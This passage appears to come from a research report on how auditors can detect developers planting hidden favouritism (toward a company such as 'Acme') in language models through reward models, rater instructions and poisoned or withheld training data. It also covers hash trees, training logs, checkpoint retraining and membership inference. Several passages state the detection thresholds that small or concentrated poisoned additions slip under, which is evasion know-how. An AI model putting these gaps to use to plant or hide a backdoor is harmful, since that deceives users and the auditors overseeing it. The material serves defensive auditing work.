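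A stricter version keeps the answer identical and changes only the request. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports such a test on an open reward model from Skywork. The same answer scored systematically higher when the request described a white person or a man. An auditor could use this design to check whether a reward model rewards treating the principal's staff differently from other users.

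Another version compares similar answers with and without a particular word. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) did this with the word "AI", using pairs of answers generated for 1,000 prompts. Three kinds of reward model designed to resist bias all favoured the answers containing the word, one of them in 96.8% of pairs. A reward model built with a "robust" method therefore still needs to be tested.

Auditors should compare reward models by how often the favoured answer scores higher, because the models' scores have no common scale. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports an average occupational bias of 26.975 points for one model and 0.002 for another, but this gap mostly reflects their different scales.

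The choice of comparison company matters just as much. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer (about 256,000 for one family of models) to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Most of the models gave higher scores to more common English words. If the same is true of names, a famous company could score higher than an obscure one without any favouritism, so the auditor should compare companies that are about equally famous.

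It also helps to ask for both the best and the worst. Christian and colleagues found that some words scored well as both the best thing ever and the worst. A company that scores well on both may just be a plausible answer to any question, whereas one that scores high for "best" and low for "worst" has a real advantage.

Asking more questions won't remove the ordinary differences between companies' scores. Suppose the average scores of innocent companies vary with a standard deviation of 0.15. Acme's bonus of 0.2 would then be unremarkable, since about one in ten innocent companies would score at least that far above the mean. The auditor needs enough comparable companies to show the normal range, and even then a careful developer could keep the bonus within it.

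Some developers train directly on the labels and never build a separate reward model, as Olmo 3's did in its preference stage. An auditor with the model from before and after that stage can still calculate a substitute score:

implied reward ≈ log(probability after ÷ probability before)

This is true up to a scale and a constant for each request. Christian and colleagues tested a version of the score that gives little weight to words neither model would use. They trained a small Gemma model to favour ten words associated with authority, and this version recovered the ten words better than the alternatives they tried.

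### Finding the source in the labels

If the reward model favours Acme, the labels may not be the cause. Christian and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preferences with the same settings. The Llama versions gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, such as "love". The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even then a similar gap remained between Qwen and the other two.

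An auditor can use the same method to find the source of a bias. The auditor trains reward models on the developer's labels, starting from several unrelated base models. If all the reward models favour Acme, the bias probably came from the labels. If only the one trained from the developer's own base model favours Acme, the bias probably came from pretraining. Christian and colleagues used models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, so this test need not be expensive.

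The auditor can also look for the bonus in the labels with a regression:

P(rater chooses a) = σ(b × F + c × Q)

F is how much more answer a favours Acme than answer b does, and Q is how much better answer a is in other respects. The fitted coefficient b is the bonus for favouring Acme. Without Q, Acme would appear to have a bonus whenever the answers that favoured it were also more accurate. Someone independent has to score the quality, because if the developer's own model scores it and favours Acme, the regression will treat that favouritism as quality.

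Movva and colleagues fitted regressions like this to seven preference datasets, controlling for length. In data from LMArena, a public site where people vote on answers, a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, largely because people voted for unsafe answers. Reversing the 1,000 labels where this was most pronounced raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Relatively few labels can therefore change a reward model's behaviour substantially if they all concern the same subject.

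The method of Movva and colleagues learned only 32 features per dataset. Favouritism that affects one label in a thousand would probably not be among them, so the auditor has to supply the list of principals. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that summarises labels as written principles, which a person can inspect for bias. Movva and colleagues report that it found fewer significant preferences than their method and missed a preference against refusals.

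### Checking the raters

A rate of 55% could mean that every rater leans slightly towards Acme, or that one rater in ten always chooses it and the others have no preference. The second case is much easier to detect if the data identifies the raters. Suppose 78 raters each made ten of the 780 relevant comparisons. In the second case, about eight of them would have chosen Acme every time. If no rater had a preference, only about one dataset in 13 would contain even one such rater.

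Movva and colleagues gave each rater a separate coefficient to allow for differences between them. The largest disagreement in one dataset was about formatting. Most raters preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues also found preferences that varied with raters' country, gender and politics, so a cluster of raters who like Acme may just come from the town where it has its factory. The auditor should check how the developer recruited these raters and whether they had any connection to the company.

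Clusters won't appear if the developer gave every rater the same biased instructions. Having independent raters judge the same comparisons would show what people choose without those instructions. If Acme really makes the best product, the new raters will choose it too. Detecting a fall from 55% to 50% requires up to about 1,560 relevant comparisons, twice as many as before, because chance now affects both sets of labels. At two minutes each, judging them would take 52 hours, but finding that many comparisons about Acme would be harder.

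The auditor should read the rater instructions before doing any of this. Raters could apply a reasonable-sounding instruction, such as to mark down "unfounded criticism of suppliers", mostly to criticism of Acme if their examples were all about Acme. The auditor therefore also needs the examples, training slides and corrections that raters received.

Even complete rater instructions don't show how the answers were generated. In two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues examined, raters received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The answers in one dataset differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question, while those in the other differed more in the values they expressed. The researchers attribute this to how each project generated its answers. Raters can express a preference about Acme only if the two answers treat Acme differently, so whoever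 generates the answers decides which preferences the labels can record.

### What reward models already favour

Political bias is common even in reward models with no known tampering. Every open reward model tested for *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The researchers then trained reward models on datasets about truthfulness, after removing explicitly political content. In 11 of 12 cases, these models also scored left-leaning statements higher.

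*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with survey answers from 60 groups of Americans. The models came closest to the answers of people from the South with less formal education. This may not contradict the earlier finding, since the surveys also covered subjects such as science and personal relationships. But the choice of measure affects the result, so auditors should choose it in advance, as with attribution methods.

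Elle also found that the seven models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, especially when the groups were political parties. Prompting the models to take a particular group's side did not reliably change these rankings. A bias that appears in reward models from several unrelated developers is poor evidence that one of them planted it.

Reward models can also exaggerate what is in the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how strongly preference for an answer correlated with superficial features such as jargon and long lists. The correlation was +0.36 for trained reward models and −0.12 for people, who on average slightly disliked these features. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with the labels should still test the reward model.

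OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains the best-documented accident in a commercial model, a harmless one in which ChatGPT began filling its metaphors with goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures than to answers to the same task that did not.

The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of "goblin". The habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks that later training on the model's own answers can reinforce such a habit. A search of GPT-5.5's example conversations found many that mentioned goblins. An auditor who had only those conversations could have thought they caused the habit, when the mentions were a result of the reward.

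OpenAI had complete access, a distinctive word to search for and employees who complained about it. The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025 and retired the personality the following March. Extra mentions of a large cloud provider would have attracted less attention, since people often have good reason to mention one.

### One sentence in place of thousands of labels

An AI model can do the rating, as one did for Olmo 3's general chat. The developer writes a prompt telling the model what to prefer. One sentence in that prompt, perhaps about protecting confidence in domestic suppliers, could affect every label without appearing in any of them.

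An auditor who receives the prompt and the rater can test that sentence by running the rater on the same pairs with and without it. One run over 200,000 pairs of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $40 at the Gemini price used earlier. Repeating the work with human raters would cost more, and they can't forget an instruction they have already read.

The AI rater may also be biased. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) describes a name-swap test in which models voted on real motions, with the same motion attributed to different parties. In all three countries studied, GPT-4o-mini supported motions notably less when they were attributed to a right-wing party. If a model like this rated answers about party policy, its labels could be partisan even if the prompt didn't mention parties. Auditors should run the name swap on the rater too.

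Developers can also write general principles for the rater, such as Claude's constitution. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned that document into a rubric of 329 separately scored items and used 89 of them in their experiments. An answer's reward was a weighted sum of its scores. They set the starting weights by having each model rank answers according to the constitution.

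They then raised the weight on conservative argument in the reward and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. For each question, they picked the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set and trained the model on it. All three models they tested moved to the right, including on political topics left out of the training. By changing only these two weights, they could move two of the models across the whole range of political lean they measured in a collection of existing models. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable.

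The questions and the available answers were the same at every setting. An auditor who searched them for planted text would find none, and the chosen answers would look like ordinary model output. The auditor would have to look for evidence in the weights and by comparing the chosen answers with the rejected ones.

Rubrics can make bias easier to find for the same reason. When Gaebler and colleagues fitted the weights to Gemma's rankings, the weight for flattering the user was positive, although the constitution discourages flattery. They could see the mistake and correct it. Someone who had read only the constitution would have expected a negative weight, so auditors need the weights and scores as well as the principles.

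A rubric can also block bias in the labels. Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to labels for job recommendations. Ordinary reward models learned the stereotypes and passed them to the final model, which also applied them to films. Reward models limited to the rubric passed on much less, because the rubric could record that an answer treated men and women differently but not which of them it favoured. Similarly, a rubric item that records whether an answer treats comparable companies differently could be used to penalise favouritism, but not to reward favouritism towards Acme. This protection depends on who writes the rubric, since a developer could add an item that only Acme's products satisfy.

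### Accident or design?

Since accidental bias is so common, a name-swap test that finds a bonus for Acme is only a reason to investigate. The bonus is more likely to be deliberate if it is specific to Acme, because accidents tend to affect broad categories, such as left-leaning statements or common words. If a reward model favours Acme over 20 companies of similar size, fame and reputation, a broad bias is probably not the cause, though a few odd labels could still produce the bonus by accident.

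The auditor can then look for the step that introduced the bonus. If the bonus was an accident, it should have an ordinary explanation that the auditor can test, as the goblins did with the Nerdy reward. If the bonus remains after removing the suspected cause and retraining, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. A sentence in the rater's prompt whose only purpose is to help Acme would be much stronger evidence of intent than any pattern in the scores.

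A developer could avoid writing that sentence by choosing among existing reward models. Models with similar scores on standard tests can have quite different values, and a high score doesn't guarantee good ones. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* describes a reward model that came second on a leading benchmark but did far worse than a smaller related model on tests of moral judgement. A developer could try ten reward models, keep the one that happens to favour Acme, and truthfully say that it scored well. The auditor should ask which others the developer tried and run the name swap on those too.

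Whatever caused the bias, the developer can remove it and let the auditor test again. The new test should include any model already in training. OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found out why its models mentioned goblins so often, and GPT-5.5 mentioned them even more often than its predecessor.

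## What can a developer withhold or alter before handing data over?

OpenAI could trace its models' goblin references to their source because it had all its own datasets and rewards. An outside auditor has only the files that the developer exports. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Claude Haiku 4.5 could flag poisoned conversations because they were in the samples it received, but even a perfect detector would have found nothing if they had been left out.

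Financial auditors have the same problem with company accounts. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard for auditors of American listed companies, distinguishes existence from completeness. Existence means that the assets and debts in the accounts are real, and completeness means that the accounts include everything they should. An auditor can test existence by picking an entry, such as 500 crates of wine, and counting them in the warehouse. But to find a loan that the company never entered, the auditor has to start outside the accounts, perhaps by writing to the company's banks.

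A search of a corpus covers only the files the developer provided, so it can't show whether any are missing. Data attribution can't show this either, because it ranks only the documents it is given. If the documents that made a model favour Acme are missing, another document will rank first, and the auditor might blame it.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, apply the same distinction to training data. They consider it very difficult to verify that a developer has disclosed everything when nobody knows what to test for. Auditors should also check that the disclosed data was used in training, because a developer can hand over data it never used. If nine-tenths of the files were not used, an auditor reading at random will need, on average, ten times as long to find a poisoned document.

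### Six kinds of gap

| Gap | What an honest handover would contain | Who else might have a copy or know |
|---|---|---|
| A missing dataset or training stage | A list of every training run, with the model saved before and after each | Data vendors, the cloud host, engineers |
| A cleaned copy instead of the original | The original and a log of every deletion and edit | The data's supplier, whoever stores the backups |
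| A false label for source or purpose | Contracts, web addresses and collection dates | Vendors, publishers, public archives |
| Rewritten text with no record of its origin | The earlier text, the rewriting instructions and the name of the model or contractor | The contractor, or the company that runs the model |
| False mixture weights | Settings files and the training software's log of what it read | Engineers, the cloud host |
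| Influence outside the corpus | Reward models, rater instructions, system prompts and any direct changes to the weights | Labelling companies, raters, engineers |

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep many of these records to protect against tampering. Their list includes a log of every change to the data, a source address and date for each crawled page, and the name of the model that wrote each synthetic example.

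Withholding data from a late training stage probably leaves the most serious gap, because late datasets are small and can have a strong effect. Baines and colleagues reversed much of their model's behaviour with 164 examples. An outsider may not even know how many stages there were. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they publish, and only about half disclosed their training stages. Even "full" access can leave out a stage. Shen and colleagues define it as the entire dataset for one or more components of training, so a developer could hand over all its pretraining data and nothing else and still meet the definition.

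A developer might reasonably remove phone numbers before exporting a file, but the same process could remove every mention of Acme. In a similar case, *AS 1105* requires the auditor to find out how a company modified electronic records that it received from an outside source and passed on.

Developers also often have a model rephrase web pages to improve them. A search for the original wording may then find nothing, and the file no longer shows who first made an argument. The new text may also carry traits of the model that rewrote it.

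A developer can hand over accurate files and still mislead an auditor by misstating the mixture weights, which determine how often each source is used in training. If it declares that it used the party newspaper once when it actually used it ten times, the auditor will badly underestimate how favourable the training data was to the party. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can also give some examples more weight through the training algorithm itself, which no transparency requirement covered when they wrote.

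The data can be complete and genuine but belong to a different model from the one released. Banerjee and Aarne describe a model swap, in which someone trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. They expect crude edits to the weights to be easier to detect than a swap, because such edits usually make the model's error jump compared with earlier saved copies, while a swapped model might show no jump. They suggest signing each saved copy cryptographically, so that an auditor can connect the released model to its documented training.

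### A handover of ten datasets

Suppose a developer has trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ten datasets and secretly made it favour Acme. It gives an auditor nine of them.

| | Dataset | Tokens | Declared source | True source | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web pages | 760 billion | Public crawl | As declared | Common Crawl |
| 2 | Code | 150 billion | Public repositories | As declared | The site hosting the code |
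| 3 | Academic papers | 60 billion | Open archives | As declared | The archives |
| 4 | News | 20 billion | Licensed | As declared | The publishers |
| 5 | Worked mathematics | 9 billion | Another company's model | As declared | That company |
| 6 | General conversations | 1 billion | Public collections | As declared | The collections' hosts |
| 7 | Business advice | 40 million | A contractor's staff | **The developer's own earlier model** | The contractor, which never did the work |
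| 8 | Preference labels | 400 million | A labelling company | As declared | The labelling company |
| 9 | Reinforcement learning prompts | 10 million | Public collections | As declared | The collections' hosts |
| 10 | Final conversations | 60 million | **Not handed over** | Written to favour Acme | The cloud host and the engineers who ran the training |

A developer could remove one of ten datasets from a one-trillion-token corpus and also leave it off the list given to an auditor. The auditor would find all nine listed datasets in the files. Those nine hold 99.994% of the tokens, so their total would match any published figure for the corpus after rounding. At 1,000 tokens per conversation, the missing dataset would contain 60,000 conversations, about as many as Lamerton and Roger used to teach a narrow loyalty.

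The business advice is in the files, so a search could still find favouritism there, but the false label makes this less likely. An auditor who believes that people wrote the advice has no reason to ask which model wrote it or what instructions that model received, and might mistake favouritism towards Acme for the writers' own opinion.

The auditor could discover both problems by starting with sources outside the handover. The contractor would say that it never wrote the advice, and the cloud host's records should include a training job that matches none of the nine datasets. That job would be easy to overlook, because at the speed of Tice and colleagues' runs it would have taken about two hours on one GPU, and a developer may run thousands of short experiments.

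### How much outsiders know

Under *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone, and original documents are more reliable than copies. Auditors must investigate when two sources disagree. However, each independent holder of training data has only partial information.

A data vendor knows what it delivered, but probably not whether the developer used it or how many times. The auditor also has to know which vendors to ask, and IBM was the only company in the index that named its licensed sources. If a vendor tampered with the data, its copy would match the developer's and both would be poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne advise extra scrutiny of bought data and say researchers still need to work out how vendors can prove it is sound.

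A cloud host can usually tell when a job ran and how many processors it used, but not what data it read. Nine of the 13 companies in the index name their computing provider, but this helps only if the provider is independent of the developer, and Google trains on its own machines.

Contractors and raters may remember instructions that never reached the auditor. Shen and colleagues think that vendors or data workers who know a disclosure is wrong may have to be the ones who push for it to be verified. Employees may know more than any of them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the EU's AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, which employees can use to report what they know. Documents still need to support an employee's account, since under *AS 1105* asking a company's staff is not enough by itself.

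The hardest case is synthetic data from the developer's own models on its own computers, because there may be no outside holder at all.

### Honest reasons for a gap

Gaps in what developers publish are normal. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on five properties of their data, such as its size, languages and whether a third party has direct access to it. The average score was 15%, and eight companies scored zero. The companies averaged 31% for explaining how they acquired the data. These scores measure public documents, so a company that scored zero may have excellent private records.

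*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the private records are always excellent. Developers build datasets through improvised decisions, which the documentation often later presents as a tidy sequence of steps. A neat account may therefore be less accurate than the messy notes it came from, so an auditor should ask for the notes.

A developer can plausibly say that it couldn't afford to store a copy of the model from every training step, but not that it couldn't afford to store the training text. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus would take up about 24 terabytes at four bytes per token, which fits on a few hard drives. Banerjee and Aarne suggest also saving the model at every training step, but acknowledge that this would probably create major storage bottlenecks. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 100,000 copies of the weights alone would take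 up about 1.4 petabytes.

Licences and privacy can also create gaps in the data. A publisher's contract may forbid the developer from sharing its articles, and a user may have a conversation deleted after a model has trained on it. Wan and colleagues generally give a company credit if it explains clearly which contract prevents disclosure. Auditors could also accept such an explanation, then ask the publisher to confirm the restriction.

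Developers also have commercial and legal reasons for secrecy. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes how hard it is to disclose enough about training data without giving away trade secrets. Shen and colleagues add that disclosure can invite copyright and privacy suits, so a developer may rationally prefer the penalty for saying too little. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. These are better reasons for withholding data from the public than for refusing a confidential audit, though a developer might fear that a court would order the auditor to hand over its copy of the data.

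If a developer's reason for withholding data is honest, it should also account for which data is missing. A licence affects everything from one publisher, including articles on unrelated topics such as football. Privacy deletions should be scattered across the data and match dated deletion requests. If the only missing files are those about Acme, or those from the last week of training, neither licensing nor privacy explains the gap.

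### How to read a refusal

A refusal is evidence of a hidden allegiance only if guilty developers refuse more often than innocent ones:

odds after refusal = odds before × (share of guilty developers who refuse ÷ share of innocent developers who refuse)

Suppose one developer in 100 has implanted an allegiance, and every guilty developer refuses to hand over its data. If 90% of innocent developers also refuse, a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 1% to only 1.1%. If 10% of innocent developers refuse, it rises to about 9%. That is enough to justify a closer look, but about ten out of eleven refusals would still come from innocent developers.

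The industry has been much closer to the 90% case on public disclosure. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March 2026 that no leading developer had published the training-data summary that EU law already required. Since none had, an auditor could hardly treat a missing summary as a sign of guilt in any one of them. Four of the five summaries the paper did review passed, most of them from small open-source teams, and IBM earned every point in the index for data and other resources. Disclosure is clearly possible, though an open-source team has fewer trade secrets to lose.

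When a developer refuses to hand over data, an auditor can learn more by offering other ways to search it. A developer that can't export licensed books could let the auditor search them on the developer's premises, and one that fears a leak could supervise the search. Each alternative removes an honest reason for refusing, so rejecting them all is stronger grounds for suspicion than rejecting the original request. The auditor's report should still state which data was missing and limit its conclusions to the data searched.

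### A lone insider or complicit leaders

An employee acting alone has to deceive colleagues as well as the auditor. Banerjee and Aarne note that junior engineers have direct access to data and weights, and that their actions are less visible within the company than an executive's. But other people keep the backups, and if changing a dataset requires two people's approval, the employee has to fool or recruit a colleague. Honest managers can give the auditor old copies to compare, but they may unknowingly pass on a false description written by the employee who poisoned the dataset.

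If the developer's leaders are complicit, they can have every internal record changed to match, so agreement between those records proves little. *AS 1105* treats a company's own information as more reliable when its controls are effective, but in this case the suspects can override those controls. The auditor therefore needs evidence from people who don't answer to those leaders.

Complicit leaders also need helpers, and any of them might talk. If 20 employees know about the loyalty and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. With three employees, the chance falls to 14%. Real conspirators would choose people less likely to report them, and they will need fewer people as AI systems take over engineers' work. An auditor would then have to rely more on vendors, cloud hosts and others outside the company.

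## How can auditors check that the data is complete and genuine?

Records that a developer had to commit to before training are better evidence than records it assembles for an audit. A developer can commit to a record easily with a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. Changing one comma in the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash and keep the file private, and an auditor who receives the file later can check that it has not changed.

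### A hash tree for four files

Suppose a corpus consists of four files: news, code, papers and conversations. The developer hashes each file to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then hashes the hashes in pairs:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The root depends on every character of the corpus. To check the file of papers, an auditor needs only that file, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor hashes the file to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the result with the published root. In the example corpus of 260 million documents, checking one document requires 28 other hashes, which fit in less than a kilobyte.

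The tree also reveals missing files. If the developer hands over only three of the files, the auditor cannot reproduce the root without h₄, so the developer has to admit that a fourth file existed. The hash of a conversation remains even if the conversation is deleted at a user's request.

A root made after training proves little, because a developer that trained on all four files could delete the conversations file, hash the other three and hand over a corpus that matches its root. Someone outside the company therefore has to receive and date the root before training starts. *OVIG* (2026) describes a scheme in which the model's owner publishes roots for the dataset and the starting model, along with the training rules, so that checkers can later reconstruct which examples belonged in each step. The developer should register one root per training run, because otherwise it could register several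 corpora and later reveal only the cleanest. Even then, the root does not show that the developer trained on these files, or that it used no others.

### Records of every change

Developers filter and edit their data for months, so an auditor also needs the history between the first version and the last. Write-once storage can preserve that history because it prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting a file before a set date. It offers more protection against complicit leaders if an independent company runs the storage.

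Banerjee and Aarne also call for tamper-proof logging. One way to expose tampering is to include the hash of each log entry in the next entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, add a signature to each entry and retire the signing key after a single use, so someone who steals the current key can't forge earlier entries.

A useful log entry would give the root before and after a change, the code that made the change and the person who approved it. Suppose an entry records that a spam filter removed 212 documents. The auditor can rerun the filter on the stored original and, if it removes only 200, ask about the other 12 deletions.

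For synthetic data, the record should also give the writing model's name and instructions, the hash of any document the model was rewriting, and the filters applied afterwards. An auditor can partly test these fields, because a model usually predicts its own writing better than text from other sources. In the ten-dataset handover, a contractor's staff supposedly wrote the business advice, but the developer's earlier model would probably predict it suspiciously well. The auditor would need access to that earlier model, and a developer that had lied about the source might not provide it.

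### Did the model train on the declared data?

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method called proof of training data for checking whether a finished model was trained on a given corpus. The developer hands over the data in the order it was used, the training code and settings, the random seeds, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The checkpoints divide the run into segments, and most developers already save them.

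The main test relies on short-lived memorisation. For a text d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

A model that has just trained on a text predicts it slightly better than similar texts it has never seen, so M jumps at the next checkpoint and then gradually fades. If the developer claims to have used a set of documents in segment 7, but M does not jump for those documents between checkpoints 6 and 7, the developer probably did not use them in that segment.

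Testing 1% of the data is enough, and together with the other basic checks it adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. In a model with 124 million parameters, the test could distinguish a training segment that used all of its claimed data from one that used only 95% of it. The effect is clearer in larger models. It weakens towards the end of training, which is a problem because late data can have a strong influence.

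Choi and colleagues also derive a random seed from the hashes of all the training documents, and this seed sets both the model's starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later leaves even one document out of its account of the data, the seed changes and so does the whole order. The model's memorisation would then fit the new order no better than chance. This could expose the omission of as few as 250 documents, as long as they were in the corpus when the developer made the seed. The method does not work for reinforcement learning, where the model writes much of its own data during training.

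Undeclared extra data is harder to find, because auditors can't measure memorisation of texts they don't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly increased one segment's data by half, the memorisation test didn't detect the addition. But the extra training changed the model's weights more than usual, which made the segment stand out, and retraining it confirmed the discrepancy. A developer that also skipped some declared data could keep the weight change normal, so auditors should retrain some randomly chosen segments too.

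Retraining detected even the smallest additions tested. These made up about 0.28% of the whole run for the 124-million-parameter model (5% of one of 18 segments) and about 0.02% for a 70-million-parameter model (one thirty-second of one of 143 segments).

The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus made up 0.00016% of the tokens, about 1/140 the share of the smaller of these additions. Retraining compares one segment at a time, which widens the gap. Documents scattered evenly through a run make up 0.00016% of each segment, while the smaller addition made up one thirty-second of its segment, nearly 20,000 times as much. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors.

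A missing training stage is much easier to detect. If a developer used ten datasets but disclosed only nine, the last checkpoint that can be traced to those nine would not match the released model. The auditor could find the mismatch by comparing the hashes of the checkpoint and the model, and the developer would have to explain it.

### Retraining part of the run

To retrain a segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint from the start of the segment, trains on the declared data in the declared order and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests this as a way to enforce rules on large training runs without repeating them in full. If a run the size of Tice and colleagues' were split into 18 equal segments, retraining one would take about 1,100 GPU-hours, or $3,300 at $3 per GPU-hour. The auditor also needs hardware similar to that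 used in the original run, which may be hard to get for a commercial model.

The result will rarely match exactly. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order on a GPU can vary from run to run. These differences build up over thousands of steps. The auditor therefore measures the discrepancy relative to how far the model moved:

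error = distance between the rerun and the checkpoint ÷ average distance moved in the segment

If honest reruns of the training give errors of up to 1%, an undisclosed addition to the data that shifts the result by 0.5% would look like normal variation. Choi and colleagues warn that small changes to the weights could carry a backdoor, so a tolerance wide enough to clear honest developers may also clear some dishonest ones.

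Frequent checkpoints reduce the computation needed for retraining but take up a lot of storage. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces this storage by hashing all the checkpoints from one pass through the data before drawing the segments to test. The developer keeps those segments and deletes the rest. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a similar idea to fine-tuning. It divides the work into blocks of layers and steps and records only what passes between blocks. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, this method slows training by 11% to 36%, and a model with 14 billion parameters needs 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples. Recording Lamerton and Roger's 60,000 conversations at that rate would take 5 to 9 terabytes.

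### Checking updates as they happen

Liu and Sharma's system avoids much of the noise problem by replaying individual updates during training, with the same compiled program. For every update, it logs fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after. After logging them, it draws a random number to decide whether to replay the update, and it replays about 1% of updates. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

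If a replay always exposes an update that used undeclared data, the chance of missing all k such updates is 0.99^k. The chance of detecting at least one is therefore 1% if there is one such update, 63% if there are 100 and 92% if there are 250. Documents scattered like Souly and colleagues' would nearly all fall in different updates, so this system could probably detect an addition far too small for Choi and colleagues' method to detect. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection rates, but their tests also spread the tampering evenly. Data concentrated in a few updates would usually escape detection, though Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor needs more examples when many are grouped together.

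The log also contains a fingerprint of every passage of a fixed length in the training data. An auditor with a suspicious passage can look up whether the developer trained on it, and could also count how often. The count would reveal, for example, that the developer had used a party newspaper ten times but declared it once.

The system has two weaknesses for an audit of a company's own leaders. It runs on the developer's machines, and for its fast version Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or alter the disguised program that signs the log, which is a strong assumption to make about a leading AI company. Xia and colleagues mention a proposal to monitor traffic between machines with a physical tap. This would make the record depend less on the developer's software, but such taps are still an open engineering problem.

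The system also does not cover what the starting weights already contain. A developer could train a loyalty into one model, then start a new run from that model and record the new run accurately. Auditors therefore need a log for every earlier model in the chain.

### Has the model seen this text?

An auditor without checkpoints or logs can still test whether a model trained on a particular text. Membership inference does this using the model's behaviour, in the simplest case by checking whether the model predicts the text unusually well. Testing a model on a publisher's copy of an article, for example, could show that the developer used the publisher's archive and left it off its list of training data.

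*Winter Soldier* cites research that found these tests performed near chance on large language models. A likely reason is that models partly forget documents that appeared only a few times in training, as Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments suggested. The memorisation test works better because it examines the model just after it has trained on the text. Ordinary language is also repetitive, so a model trained on ten similar articles may predict another one well.

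For stronger tests, auditors train many reference models, some with the text and some without, to learn what score to expect when a text was or wasn't in the training data. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers had mostly used weaker tests on large models. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) scaled up one of the strongest tests to models of up to 1 billion parameters, with reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The test worked, but its AUC, the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

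That is too weak to settle whether a model trained on one document, but an auditor can combine results from many. Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.6 and its scores follow a bell curve. Texts from the training data then score about 0.36 standard deviations higher on average than other texts. Suppose the auditor compares 200 of the publisher's articles with 200 similar articles that the developer could not have used. If the model trained on the publisher's articles, the expected difference is about 3.6 standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as chance. However, it is difficult to find 200 outside articles that are similar in every other way. If they are newer, for instance, the model may score them differently because of their subjects.

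More recent work also tests whole datasets. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) has the fine-tuned model generate examples, then compares their meaning and wording with those of the suspected dataset. The evidence weakens when that dataset was a small fraction of a larger mix, as an implant would be. No form of membership inference can find a document that the auditor doesn't already have or suspect.

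### Marker texts

Data suppliers can plant marker texts in their data to make it much easier to prove later that a model was trained on it. In *Winter Soldier*, models trained on the markers learned to continue a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training data. The markers made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and the models did as well on standard tests as models trained without the markers.

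The main advantage is a guarantee against false accusations. The data's owner picks the response at random from the model's vocabulary of V tokens, so a model that never trained on the markers has only an ℓ/V chance of including the right token among its ℓ most likely guesses. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens and 20 guesses, that chance is about 0.04% per token, or about 1 in 10³⁴ for getting ten such tokens right. In the study's tests, the probability of a false detection fell below 1 in 10⁵⁵. Membership inference has no comparable guarantee, because nobody knows exactly how a model would have scored a text if it had not trained on it.

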